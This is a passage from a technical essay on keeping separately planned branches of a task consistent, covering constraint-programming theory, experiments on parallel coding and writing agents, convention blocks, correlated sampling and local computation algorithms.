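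Having each parent compare its own branches may cover only a small share of the pairs. Suppose the root has ten parents below it, each with ten branches. The parents then compare 450 pairs in total. The other 4,500 pairs have branches under different parents, so only the root can compare them, and it receives only what the parents pass up.

Agreement on a single value is much easier to check. If A and B assumed the same number of guests, and so did A and C, then B and C did too, so 99 comparisons are enough for a hundred branches. This shortcut doesn't work for clashes, because B's and C's sessions can be at the same time even if A's is at a different time from both. A program can find matching start times by sorting the reported times and looking for duplicates, but it can't so easily find contradictions between long passages by sorting them. Both shortcuts also depend on the branches reporting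 their choices, which the workshop's branches did not do.

### When every pair fits and the whole does not

Suppose three sessions must take place at different times, and the only slots are 9:00 and 10:00. A planner who checked each pair of sessions separately would find that every pair fits, even though no timetable can fit all three.

Comparing the sessions in the finished timetable pair by pair would reveal a clash, because at least two must share a slot. But it wouldn't reveal that the timetable can't be repaired, since moving either clashing session makes it clash with the third. This is a difficulty for any language-model planner that merges partial plans afterwards.

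Constraint programmers distinguish local consistency, where small groups of variables can satisfy the constraints among themselves, from the existence of a solution to the whole problem. The usual local test for pairs, arc consistency, requires every option for one variable to have a compatible option for the other. Our three sessions pass this test, because if one takes 9:00, another can take 10:00.

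The requirement that several values all differ is not semantically global, because we can replace it with a list of pairs that must differ. But a solver that checks each pair separately may rule out fewer values. Suppose three sessions need different times. Two can be only at 9:00 or 10:00, and the third can be at 9:00, 10:00, 11:00 or 12:00. Checking pairs separately doesn't rule out any time for the third session. A solver that considers all three together can rule out 9:00 and 10:00 for the third, because the first two will fill those times. Bessière and Van Hentenryck call a constraint operationally global if every way of splitting it loses information of this kind. They call it algorithmically global if a split would keep the information but take more time or memory.

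As with the sum, better-chosen small constraints can recover some of what is lost by checking pairs. *Decompositions of All Different, Global Cardinality and Related Constraints* (Bessiere, 2009) shows that simple arithmetic constraints can replace the all-different requirement and still give a solver a global view. For the three sessions, counting is enough to show that they can't all have different slots, since there are only two slots.

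#### Dependencies that form a tree

Local consistency is enough to guarantee a solution when every constraint involves only two choices and the constraints form a tree. This means that if each choice is drawn as a dot, with a line between any two that constrain each other, the lines form no loops. Local consistency here means that every option has a compatible option at the other end of each line. Freuder's *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (1982) covers this case as part of a more general account of when a search never has to undo a choice.

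We can find a solution by starting anywhere, picking any option and working outwards along the lines. Each new choice has only one settled neighbour, and we know it has an option compatible with that neighbour. This can fail in a loop, because the last choice has two settled neighbours and may have no option compatible with both. The three sessions form a loop, since each must avoid the other two.

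The tree in this result is a tree of dependencies, which need not match the tree of delegation. For example, a question may be split into three branches that all constrain one another. When the dependencies do form a tree, whoever makes a choice needs only a short context, because they have to see only one neighbour's choice. They still have to see that choice, since two branches joined by a single dependency can be planned for different numbers of guests if the choices are made independently.

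Constraints on many variables at once can undermine guarantees of this kind. Thorstensen uses the example of colouring a map-like network with three colours so that no neighbours match, a problem with no known fast solution in general. Adding one constraint that covers every variable but forbids nothing makes the network count as simple by several standard measures, but the problem is still just as hard.

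### Arguments and stories

Checking parts in groups of a fixed size cannot catch every contradiction in a story or an argument. For example, the first chapter of a detective story might establish that exactly one of five suspects committed the crime, while five more chapters, written separately, each clear a different suspect. Any five of the six chapters are consistent, but all six together are not. If we leave out one of the later chapters, its suspect could be guilty, and if we leave out the first, there may be a sixth suspect. With ten suspects, a check of any ten of the eleven chapters would find nothing wrong.

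A running list of the remaining suspects would solve this, just as subtotals solve the budget problem. But while an organiser knows from the start to add up money, the writers of a story may not know which list they needed until the contradiction appears, and a long text could contain thousands of facts that might matter later. Some aspects of coherence, such as whether an argument gives its main point enough weight, are even harder to put on a list. Thorstensen's definition of a global constraint requires an algorithm that can quickly accept or reject any proposed solution, and it isn't clear what that algorithm would be for the coherence of an argument.

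Ought worried that large trees of questions could fail in a similar way without anyone noticing. It suggested giving workers a command that turns the entire tree into data, which they could then ask helpers to examine. But the helpers would also see only small pieces, so reasoning about the tree would probably be hard for the same reasons as the original question, and a system that could do it well might not have needed the command. Giving the finished text to one reader would avoid this problem, but only if the reader can take in the whole text.

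## How often does this go wrong in experiments and in current AI systems?

No study gives a general rate for conflicts between branches. In one paper, the rate was about 0.1% on one kind of task and 97% on another. Much depends on how researchers choose the tasks. Workers who can't see each other often fail at tasks chosen because their parts have to agree on something, but direct conflicts are much harder to find in tasks from real projects, partly because other things go wrong first. All the direct evidence is about code, since researchers can test each part of a program alone and then test the parts together.

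### Tasks with a conflict built in

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assembled 155 pairs of programming tasks. In 85 of the pairs, both tasks change the same piece of code. For example, one task might be to make a sort ignore capital letters, and the other to make it run in descending order. One line of code could do both, but two agents working separately may each rewrite the existing line to do only one. In the other 70 pairs, the two pieces of code have to exchange data, so the program fails if one agent's function returns a list and the other's expects a labelled table.

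Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on 85 of the 155 pairs. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which the final code did both jobs.

| Who did the work | Same piece of code | Exchanging data |
|---|---|---|
| One agent did both tasks | 62 | 86 |
| One agent gave each task to a sub-agent | 58 | 77 |
| A second agent continued from the first one's finished work | 54 | 77 |
| Two agents worked in parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |

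Mediratta and colleagues measured conflict directly by running each agent's own tests as well as the joint ones. Across the parallel runs, in 58% of the failures on the same piece of code, both halves passed their own tests but no way of combining them passed the joint tests. When the tasks involved exchanging data, 53% of the failures came from halves that merged without trouble but didn't match on a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data. By contrast, when a single agent did both tasks, 92% of its failures came from code that didn't meet the requirements.

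An agent that delegates to sub-agents is the closest of these arrangements to a parent with branches, and it did only a little worse than an agent working alone. The delegating agent had read both requirements and could presumably tell each sub-agent about the other's job, which the two unaware agents could not learn. The loss was larger in six other setups with open-weight models, where delegating lowered average success from 60% to 46% on the same piece of code and from 72% to 59% on exchanging data.

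In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program and let them message each other. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed both features in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent doing both. In one case, the two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the parameter values their code should use, so their work didn't fit together. The 25% measures overall success, so it also reflects ordinary coding mistakes.

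On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop would happen even without conflicts, because more features have to work. The two-agent result is what we would expect if each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time. At that rate, three agents would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were lower, so poor coordination probably explains part of the drop.

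#### Lists against dictionaries

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) examined a single open choice more closely. Two agents each wrote some of the functions in a class, a unit of code whose functions share the same data. The functions only work together if both agents store that data in the same way. The combined code passed 58% of its tests on average when the agents had full descriptions of the functions, and 25% when they had only the functions' names and inputs.

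The missing detail made the task harder even for a single agent writing the whole class, whose score fell from 89% to 56%. The pair's score fell by the same amount, from 58% to 25%, so its fall doesn't indicate a growing number of conflicts. The loss from splitting the work stayed near 30 points throughout. Part of that loss arose because the single agent could see the code that sets up the shared data and the pair could not. When Chacón Sartori showed that code to all the agents in a follow-up, the average gap was about 16 points.

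Even that gap only measures the damage done by opposite choices, not how often agents would make them on their own. Chacón Sartori told one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries, and kept these instructions in the follow-up.

Mismatches between the two agents' code also varied in how much damage they did. Chacón Sartori used a program to look for structural mismatches. When the agents had full descriptions, the program flagged 23 of the 51 classes, but 13 of those still passed at least half of their tests. When the agents had only names and inputs, it flagged 30 classes, and 29 of those passed fewer than half. Two agents can store data differently inside their own functions without causing trouble, as long as the functions exchange it in a form that both can use.

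### Tasks from real projects

The rates of 0.1% and 97% both come from *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026), which counts a conflict only when a test passes with either agent's work alone but fails when the two are combined. This excludes ordinary mistakes, which would show up in one agent's work alone.

The higher rate comes from a test in which Xia and colleagues wrote a script that changed how a function in Django, a widely used web framework, had to be called. An agent that didn't know about the change then wrote code that used the function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, as expected, because the researchers had designed the change to break it.

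For the lower rate, researchers had agents separately redo 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had made. Only 1 of 834 runs produced a conflict. An earlier version of the analysis had found many more, but most were grading errors. The researchers had run each agent's work only on that agent's tests but the combined work on both sets, so a mistake that one agent had made alone could look like a conflict.

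The rate of one conflict in 834 runs probably underestimates how often conflicts would occur in new work. Xia and colleagues kept only pairs of changes whose original versions merged cleanly. In one typical batch, they discarded about 36% of the candidate pairs because the original changes clashed in the text of the code. Human reviewers had also approved all the changes and may have removed incompatibilities before the agents saw the tasks. Xia and colleagues therefore warn that neither of their rates measures how often conflicts occur in practice.

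### What happens when coding agents use sub-agents

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* reports a more realistic experiment, in which current coding agents decided for themselves when to split a job. Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3) each attempted 354 tasks twice, once with the option of starting sub-agents and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs. The tasks ranged from fixing a single bug to rebuilding entire programs.

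Overall, sub-agents hurt more than they helped. On 100 bug fixes, Claude Code's success rate dropped from 83% to 59% when sub-agents were available, and Kimi Code's dropped from 77% to 59%, while Codex's stayed at 71%. Sub-agents were more useful on the 28 longest tasks, where Claude Code's rate rose from 7% to 21% and Codex's from 21% to 25%, while Kimi Code's didn't change. Across all 354 tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 11.9 percentage points for Claude Code to a gain of 2.3 points for Codex, which was small enough to be chance. On average, runs with sub-agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens and took longer.

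These success rates measure only the overall result, but the researchers also looked for coordination failures directly. At least two people read the record of every run in which the agent could use sub-agents, alongside the same agent's attempt without them. They found 804 failures in 650 of the 1,062 runs. Some of the counts were:

| Failure | Count |
|---|---|
| Agents changed the same or related files at the same time | 213 |
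| Some parallel work took up time or resources needed elsewhere | 166 |
| Work started, stopped or reached the main agent at the wrong time | 166 |
| One agent disturbed another's working environment | 54 |
| A sub-agent received incomplete instructions | 23 |
| Nobody was responsible for a necessary part | 16 |
| Sub-agents had no agreement on how their parts should interact | 5 |

Only the last of these is clearly a case of branches making a shared choice differently, and it makes up 0.6% of the failures. The 23 incomplete instructions are related, since a sub-agent that lacks a requirement has to guess, but its guess doesn't necessarily conflict with another sub-agent's. In one of the 16 cases where part of the task was left unassigned, Kimi Code assigned five sub-agents to rebuild a software package but gave none of them its core module. The result passed none of the tests.

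#### Are incompatible choices really that rare?

The people labelling the runs counted failures even when the agent recovered, so repairs by main agents may not fully explain the low count. One of their examples is the mismatch over file permissions from the first section, although the main agent had a chance to fix it after a test run exposed it. Repairs could still have hidden some conflicts, because a main agent that fixes two parts while joining them leaves little evidence of the conflict. *SquidAgent* (2026), another coding system, relies on a final review to correct inconsistencies when its planning of shared conventions is switched off.

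Some incompatible choices are also counted in other categories. In one run, Codex's main agent built a program with one arrangement of modules, and a sub-agent then replaced two of its files with versions that used a different arrangement. The researchers correctly counted this as simultaneous changes to files, but the two agents had also made different design choices. The counts don't show how many of the other 212 cases also involved conflicting designs. Many may not have, since two agents can overwrite each other's work even when they agree on the design.

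Agents sometimes interfered with each other by making the same choice. Two of Claude Code's sub-agents picked the folder /tmp/t1 for their test files, and each deleted and recreated it. One then kept working with the other's files without realising. The workshop plan has the same problem when every branch budgets for a projector and only one should.

But there are also reasons to think incompatible choices were rare in these runs. In 200 of the 354 tasks, the agents had to reproduce an existing program or library, so they could look up how it behaved instead of deciding for themselves. Main agents sometimes wrote the shared code first and told the sub-agents how to connect to it. The sub-agents also had fewer chances to conflict than the number of runs suggests. In a typical Codex run, two or more sub-agents were active at once only about 24% of the time, and in some runs they only investigated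 the problem and wrote nothing. Other runs ran out of time before the main agent could combine the sub-agents' work, so any incompatibility went undetected.

The most likely explanation is that existing programs and main agents settled many of the choices, and that some of the remaining conflicts were recorded under other labels. This is encouraging for coding agents that can share files and consult a reference. It is weaker evidence about branches that answer an open question separately, such as the workshop's, which had no shared files and nothing to look up.

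### Running over a shared limit

Whole-task requirements caused far more trouble than missing agreements did. Each run had a time limit for the whole job, like the workshop's budget. In 154 cases, main agents started so much parallel work that too little time or other resources remained for essential parts. In another 128, a sub-agent stopped before finishing. Together these make up 35% of all failures, although some of the early stops may have had causes other than the time limit.

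In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. It spent 17.5 minutes preparing the shared code and then divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents, assuming that each could work for up to two hours. Two sub-agents reported back in time, and the other 18 were still working at the deadline. The main agent never got to combine and test the parts, and the program passed only 92 of 440 tests.

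Dividing the time in advance would have helped only if the main agent had used the right total. The overrun is also easier to notice than one in a money budget. A deadline stops the work and leaves an incomplete program that anyone can test, whereas a workshop plan that costs $66,000 can look complete until someone adds up the prices.

### Documents written in parallel

Researchers have also compared long documents written in parallel with documents written in order, but they scored overall quality and didn't count contradictions. In *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o planned the main point and length of each paragraph, then wrote the paragraphs either in order, with access to all the earlier text, or in parallel. For pieces of 2,000 to 4,000 words, the parallel versions scored 85.6 out of 100 for quality, compared with 90.2 for those written in order. For longer pieces,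 the scores were 80.9 and 87.5. Coherence fell the most, by about 6%.

Both versions followed the same plan, so the parallel writers already shared some of their choices. The model also occasionally repeated things from earlier paragraphs when it wrote in order. GPT-4o was also the judge, and an average score can hide a serious problem. For example, a report might lose only a few points for coherence even though one section recommends a project and another assumes it has been cancelled.

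*RAPID* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference in encyclopedia-style articles. Its system plans which sections depend on others and writes them in that order. Without the plan, it writes sections in parallel. On 100 topics, its GPT-4o articles scored 4.61 out of 5 for organisation with the plan and 4.47 without it. The articles without the plan also made fewer factual claims, about 365 on average against 448, so the two sets differed in more than how well their sections fitted together.

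Parallel writing does no harm when the parts are independent. *Improving LLM Reasoning via Dependency-Aware Query Decomposition and Logic-Parallel Content Expansion* (2025) reports that, in a test on answers whose main points didn't depend on each other, expanding the points in parallel caused no loss of quality. This agrees with the argument about interchangeable answers. It also means that the average loss of quality over many documents depends on how many of them have parts that need to fit together.

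### Splitting a question at equal cost

Systems with several workers often use more computing than a single model, which can hide how much splitting a question hurts their performance. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed this advantage by giving every system the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. Their questions required linking several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the river that runs through it.

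One of their systems resembles factored cognition. A planner splits the question into a few roughly independent subtasks, workers solve them in parallel, and another model combines the results. With 10,000 tokens, this system answered 39.9% of questions correctly on average, compared with 42.6% for a single model. With 1,000 tokens, the gap was larger, at 36.9% compared with 41.8%. Splitting did better only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

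The loss in accuracy seems to have come from breaking up the question rather than from working in parallel, perhaps because details disappeared between one worker and the next. At 10,000 tokens, a system whose workers took the steps in order and passed their results along scored 38.7%, slightly worse than the parallel system. Three other systems gave the whole question to several workers, who debated it, took different roles or answered it independently. All three scored within one percentage point of the single model.

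Tran and Kiela measured only accuracy, and their questions have one right answer, so workers had little room to make equally good but incompatible choices. Splitting can therefore cause a loss like the 2.7 points at 10,000 tokens even without the conflicts seen in the coding experiments. Tran and Kiela also used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they badly corrupted the context by replacing 70% of its tokens with random ones, the single model lost its lead to the system that took steps in order.

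### An early experiment with human judges

Long before these experiments, Ought tested whether people could evaluate an argument when none of them saw all of it. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes the test, which used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Each judge then assessed one step at a time, such as whether a quotation supported a subclaim or whether the subclaims supported the main claim, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

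This tested judges who had little context. It did not test conflict between branches, because one expert wrote all the subclaims for each claim after reading the whole review, so nobody had to make a choice that might clash with someone else's.

Ought analysed 49 of these argument trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. At the full depth of two levels, 11 claims passed, of which 10 were true (a precision of 0.91), but the other 14 true claims failed (a recall of 0.42). Ought chose how to combine the judges' ratings after seeing the data, and other reasonable choices lowered the precision to 0.60. The results didn't establish that two levels worked better than one. They are also harder to generalise because Ought's employees wrote the claims to suit small trees.

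Ought examined nine false claims that passed under a different setting. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that essential evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit, but he or she meant immature people in their twenties. Other remarks in the review made this clear, including one that described an activist as a college graduate. The second expert couldn't fit enough of these remarks into a short quotation, so the judges never saw them.

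Eight of the nine arguments also contained steps that were too complex for the judges. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Judges accepted the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could respond only with quotations, so they could not point out that the argument had skipped a step.

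## Can the shared choices be settled before the branches start?

In the coding experiments, existing programs and main agents probably settled many choices before the sub-agents started. A parent can do the same deliberately. Before asking for prices, the workshop's parent could write "80 guests, Tuesday and Wednesday" at the top of each of its three questions. This is a short convention block, a written list of shared choices that every branch receives before it starts.

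### Fixing the guests and the dates

Once the parent has fixed the guests and the dates, the three questions no longer depend on each other's assumptions. In the notation of the induction argument, let z stand for the shared choices and A(q₁, z) for the acceptable answers to q₁ given those choices. The parent now needs a weaker condition than before:

if a₁ is in A(q₁, z), a₂ is in A(q₂, z), and so on up to aₖ, then f(a₁, …, aₖ) is in A(q).

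With z fixed, each branch has one acceptable set of assumptions instead of four, so the branches' assumptions always match. Statisticians call this conditioning: things that vary together can become independent once we know what they have in common. Fixing z doesn't split the budget between the branches, so the parent still has to give each branch an allotment or check the total.

The parent has to choose z before it has the prices. If it picks 120 guests, there may be no plan under $60,000, even though 80 guests would have been affordable. It could instead try every combination and keep the best plan. Three shared choices with four options each make 64 combinations. Each combination takes a full run of the tree, with one answer from each of the three branches, for a total of 192 answers. If each branch depends on only two of the three choices, it has 16 cases to answer, and 48 answers cover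 all 64 combinations. But each further four-option choice multiplies the number of combinations by four, so ten choices make more than a million.

A compromise that takes less work is to let one branch go first. The venue branch could choose the headcount and dates using real room prices, then pass them to the other two. This takes longer than running all three at once, but the parent doesn't have to guess them.

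### How SquidAgent writes conventions in advance

*SquidAgent* combines these ideas in a system for writing code and long documents. Its starting point is that language models, when they plan a job, usually list explicit dependencies, such as a page that needs data from another file. They tend to overlook implicit ones, such as naming and formatting, which a single agent would settle as it went along. The system works as follows:

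1. A planner splits the request into tasks and notes which ones need the results of others. A program then sorts the tasks into layers, so that each task depends only on earlier layers.
2. In the same response, the planner predicts how many tokens each task's output will take, and how many it would need to write down the shared conventions for each layer.
3. For each layer, the program compares the cost of doing the tasks one after another with the cost of doing them in parallel.
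4. If parallel work is clearly cheaper, the planner writes a convention block for that layer. Its instructions are to make one unambiguous choice per convention, show the exact syntax, and cover every ambiguous decision that independent workers might settle differently.
5. Each worker starts from a copy of the planner's whole conversation, including the conventions, and writes its own files. If parallel work isn't clearly cheaper, the planner does the tasks itself, in order.
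6. At the end, the planner reviews all the files for consistency.

For a layer of tasks with predicted lengths τ₁ to τₙ, the costs in the third step are

serial cost = τ₁ + … + τₙ

parallel cost = longest τ + re-exploration + alignment.

Re-exploration is the effort workers spend rediscovering things the planner already knows, and alignment is the effort of making their outputs fit together. SquidAgent treats re-exploration as zero because the workers inherit the planner's conversation, and it estimates alignment from the predicted length of the convention block. It runs a layer in parallel only if the predicted effort of running it serially is more than 1.9 times that of running it in parallel. The margin allows for rough predictions, since a task's real length can differ from its predicted length by a factor of two to five.

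These are some of its decisions:

| Layer | Predicted tokens for conventions | Serial cost ÷ parallel cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chapters of a mathematics textbook | 2,500 | 5.09 | Parallel |
| The textbook's four appendices | 6,000 | 1.45 | Serial |
| Five reference documents for a cloud service | 3,500 | 3.31 | Parallel |
| Three guides to the same service | 3,000 | 1.64 | Serial |
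| Four scripts that analyse climate data | 2,000 | 3.53 | Parallel |
| Three reports on the scripts' results | 5,000 | 0.93 | Serial |

If the chapters are equally long, the first ratio means about 14,000 tokens each. Writing them in order would take 84,000 tokens, compared with 14,000 for one chapter plus 2,500 for the conventions. The appendices must cite the chapters' theorems by their exact numbers, and the climate reports must quote exact results. The planner can't put those details in a convention block before the earlier layer exists, so it reads the finished files first and does the later tasks itself.

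SquidAgent's choice between parallel and sequential work is less reliable when the ratio is near the cutoff. For a set of workshop handouts that had to match several slide decks, the ratio was 2.00 in the plan it carried out, so it used parallel workers. In three repeat plans, the ratio was between 1.53 and 1.88, which would have led it to work sequentially.

#### Did the convention blocks help?

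Across nine tasks, SquidAgent produced 38.1 words of finished work per second, compared with 17.2 for Claude Code alone. The researchers then removed one component at a time on four of the tasks. Without convention planning, mean speed fell from 42.9 to 32.6 words per second. It fell to 30.9 when workers didn't inherit the planner's conversation, and to 29.1 when every layer with several tasks ran in parallel.

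This experiment measured speed, not consistency. In the version without conventions, the final review had to fix any mismatches, so the loss of speed suggests that there were more of them. But the researchers didn't count mismatches or report quality scores for the reduced versions.

They did score the complete systems, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. SquidAgent met 98.2% of the requirements on average and Claude Code 97.1%. One task, a linear algebra tutorial in six files, had seven checks for consistent notation, such as whether vectors are bold or have arrows. SquidAgent passed every check on this task, but so did four of the seven systems it was compared with, including Claude Code. The request also named the seven choices, so the task gives little evidence about whether the planner would discover choices that nobody mentions.

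After the experiment with lists and dictionaries, Chacón Sartori recommended that specifications name the data structures as well as describe what each function does, and that developers improve an incomplete specification before adding tools to analyse conflicts afterwards. The equivalent for the workshop would be a convention block that states whether prices include tax, as well as the headcount and dates.

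### Agreeing without listing every choice

A convention block covers only the choices that somebody wrote down. Branches can also agree by following a common procedure, which may settle choices that the parent never listed.

#### A tie-breaking rule

The parent could tell every branch to take the smallest acceptable number whenever the question leaves a number open. If all three branches consider 80 and 120 guests, they will all assume 80. The rule fails if they consider different options, for instance if the catering branch counts guests in tables of ten and the travel branch in coaches of 50.

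A rule can also make branches choose differently when they should, as when only one of them should include the projector. The parent can give all three branches the list "catering, travel, venue" and tell them that the last one listed that can supply a shared item should budget for it. This works even if the branches are identical models, because each has a different name on the list.

#### A shared random number

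Suppose each branch would assume 80 guests 90% of the time and 120 otherwise. The parent can draw one random number between 0 and 1, send it to every branch, and tell them to assume 80 if the number is below 0.9 and 120 otherwise. Each branch still assumes 80 guests 90% of the time, but now they always agree. With ten branches and five such choices, each with its own random number, the chance that the branches agree on all five rises from 0.5% to 100%.

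This works less well if the branches have different probabilities. In the earlier example, two branches had a 90% chance of choosing 80 guests and the third had a 10% chance. With a shared number, all three agree when it is below 0.1 or above 0.9, which happens 20% of the time, compared with 9% when they choose separately.

Computer scientists call the general problem correlated sampling. Two players each have their own probabilities for a set of options, and they see the same random numbers but can't talk. In the standard solution, both go down one long random list. Each entry suggests an option and gives a number between 0 and 1, and each player takes the first option whose number is below their own probability for it. Let δ be the total variation distance between the players' probabilities, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Bavarian, Ghazi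 and colleagues (2016), in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, proved that this method has the best possible guarantee. The players disagree with probability at most

2δ / (1 + δ),

and no method can promise less for every pair of players. When δ is 0.1, this comes to about 18%. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) compares this with players who can talk, who can get the probability of disagreement down to δ itself, or 10% here. Silence therefore less than doubles the disagreement. The same paper applies the idea to speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts text for a larger one to check.

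Giving every branch the same random seed would not make their shared choices match. A model uses a new random number for each token, and the headcount might be the 40th token in one branch and the 200th in another, so the two branches would use different random numbers to choose it. The parent has to attach the random number to the choice, which means the branches must at least identify it as the same choice.

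Shared randomness also helps branches agree when they estimate the same quantity from different evidence. Suppose two branches estimate attendance at 84 and 86. Rounding to the nearest ten gives 80 and 90, and any other fixed rounding rule would separate close estimates at other values. If the parent instead gives both branches the same grid, with steps of 20 and a random starting point, they round to different values only when a boundary falls between 84 and 86. The chance of that is 2 in 20, as it would be for any two estimates that differ by 2.

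*Reproducibility in Learning* (Pitassi and colleagues, 2022) studies learning algorithms with this property. When run on two samples from the same source, they return exactly the same output with high probability. The definition lets both runs use the same random string. According to *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024), for some learning tasks no algorithm has the property if the runs draw their random strings separately.

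#### Stored answers

A branch that needs a headcount could also ask for one as a separate question. Ought suggested storing every answer and reusing it for identical questions. If the venue branch asks "How many guests will attend?" and gets 80, the catering branch will also get 80 when it asks the same question later. Ought proposed this to save work, but it also makes the branches agree on any choice they pose as a question.

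A stored answer is reused only when the wording of the question matches, so a differently worded question such as "How many people need lunch?" would start a new search. Ought considered two ways to find more matches. A system can hide details that a worker doesn't need to see, so that questions which differ only in those details count as the same, or it can learn to predict when two questions mean the same thing. Two branches that ask at the same moment could still get different answers unless one waits for the other. A stored answer also doesn't help a branch that assumes 80 guests without asking.

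### Separate answers from one solution

A branch of theoretical computer science deals with almost exactly this problem. In *Fast Local Computation Algorithms*, Rubinfeld, Tamir and colleagues (2011) consider tasks whose solutions are too large to write out, so a user asks for one piece at a time. A task may have several acceptable solutions. Unlike the workshop's branches, a local computation algorithm guarantees that, with high probability, all the pieces it returns belong to the same solution. It must also answer each question in much less time than it would take to read the whole input.

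Suppose an organiser wants to run several talks at once. Talk B shares one speaker with talk A and another with talk C, so B can't run alongside either. The organiser wants a set of talks that don't clash, chosen so that adding any other talk would cause a clash. Both {B} and {A, C} qualify. Three workers each decide whether one of the talks is in the set. If each starts from its own talk and includes it, all three talks will be included, and B will clash with A and C. *Space-efficient Local Computation Algorithms* (2011) notes that many greedy methods of this kind reach very different solutions depending on which question comes first.

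Shared random numbers solve the problem. Suppose A gets 0.6, B gets 0.3 and C gets 0.8, and a talk is included unless it clashes with an included talk that has a lower number. B has the lowest number, so its worker answers yes. The workers for A and C each see that B has a lower number, work out that B is included, and answer no. The workers exchange no messages, because each can work out what the others will conclude. Some of the original algorithms relied on a record of earlier answers or couldn't handle parallel questions, but follow-up work removed both limitations. In those later algorithms, a short random string and the input together determine every piece of the solution. *Best of Two Local Models* (2014) describes the setting as a group of servers that don't communicate or store earlier answers.

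With language models, the catering branch would run the venue branch's question itself, using the same random numbers, to see which headcount comes out. This can take a lot of computation, because the venue's answer may depend on other branches in turn. If each task has up to d neighbours, and the neighbours could agree in t rounds of messages, a worker can reproduce the result by looking at about dᵗ parts of the input, which is 125 for five neighbours and three rounds.

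The method also works only when each piece of the solution depends on a small part of the problem. Rubinfeld and colleagues give the counterexample of checking whether a long list contains an odd number of ones. Any entry can change the answer, so the algorithm has to read them all. A budget is similar, since any branch's price can push the total over the limit.

#### Making one solution stand out

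The isolation lemma, which Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani introduced in 1987, takes a different approach. It concerns perfect matchings, which pair everyone in a group with a suitable partner. Suppose a workshop has two mentors, Ana and Ben, and two students, Chloe and Dev, and either mentor suits either student. There are two perfect matchings: Ana with Chloe and Ben with Dev, or Ana with Dev and Ben with Chloe. If four processors each check whether a different mentor-student pair can be part of a perfect matching, all four will correctly answer yes, and their combined answers will give each mentor two students. Prathik, Prayas and Sreenivas (2022), in *Parallel Algorithms for Perfect Matchings*, describe the core problem as getting all the processors to look for the same solution.

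The remedy is to give each possible pair a random whole number as its weight and look for the matching with the lowest total. Suppose the weights are 3 for Ana and Chloe, 5 for Ben and Dev, 2 for Ana and Dev, and 7 for Ben and Chloe. The totals are 8 and 9, so the first matching is chosen. Each processor can check whether its own pair belongs to the matching with the lowest total, and their answers fit together because there is only one such matching.

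Ties are unlikely even with a huge number of matchings. With n possible pairs and weights drawn uniformly from 1 to N, the lightest matching is unique with probability at least 1 − n/N. Once all the other weights are fixed, a pair can be in one lightest matching but not in another only if its weight equals one particular value, which happens with probability at most 1/N. Every tie involves at least one such pair, so the probability of a tie is at most n/N. For the four pairs above and weights up to 100, the lightest matching is unique at least 96% of the time.

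Before the lemma, fast parallel methods could already tell whether a perfect matching exists. That question has one right answer, so the induction argument works for it. Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bipartite Matching is in NC* that uniqueness was crucial for constructing a matching. They also proved that when the people form two separate groups, such as mentors and students, a fast parallel algorithm can find a matching without randomness.

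For the workshop, the lemma is more useful as an explanation than as a method. Every processor in the matching problem has access to all the people and weights. The catering branch can't find the complete plan with the lowest weight without also solving the venue and travel questions, which it was supposed to avoid.

### Inherited assumptions in safety arguments

Engineers who write safety arguments have long recorded shared assumptions in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that breaks a claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe", into smaller claims and finally into evidence. The author can attach an assumption to a claim, or a context that defines its terms or limits its scope. Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), both apply to the whole argument beneath that claim, so nobody has to repeat them, and the supporting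 argument should not contradict the context. A justification, which explains why the author chose a claim or approach, applies only where the author attaches it.

The same rule determines where a parent should put a convention. If the venue branch records "80 guests" as its own assumption, everything below that branch inherits it, but the caterer doesn't. The assumption has to go on the lowest step above every branch that needs it, which here is the root. A choice that affects only two rooms can stay lower down, where it won't take up space in the other branches' prompts. The parent has to copy the assumption into each prompt that needs it, because an isolated model receives only its prompt, whereas someone reading a diagram can apply the inheritance rule themselves.

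The notation records assumptions without testing them, and the standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". One of the standard's examples is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard, on the assumption that they identified all the credible ones. If they missed one, the system could be unsafe even if every claim about an individual hazard is correct.

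### Missing, long and mistaken conventions

Nobody foresees every choice, and a few omissions can undo most of the benefit of a convention block. Suppose a job for ten branches has 20 open choices, and each branch picks the usual option 90% of the time. Even if the block settles 18 of them, all ten branches will agree on both of the other two only about 12% of the time. SquidAgent's planner has instructions to be exhaustive, but the system still ends with a consistency review.

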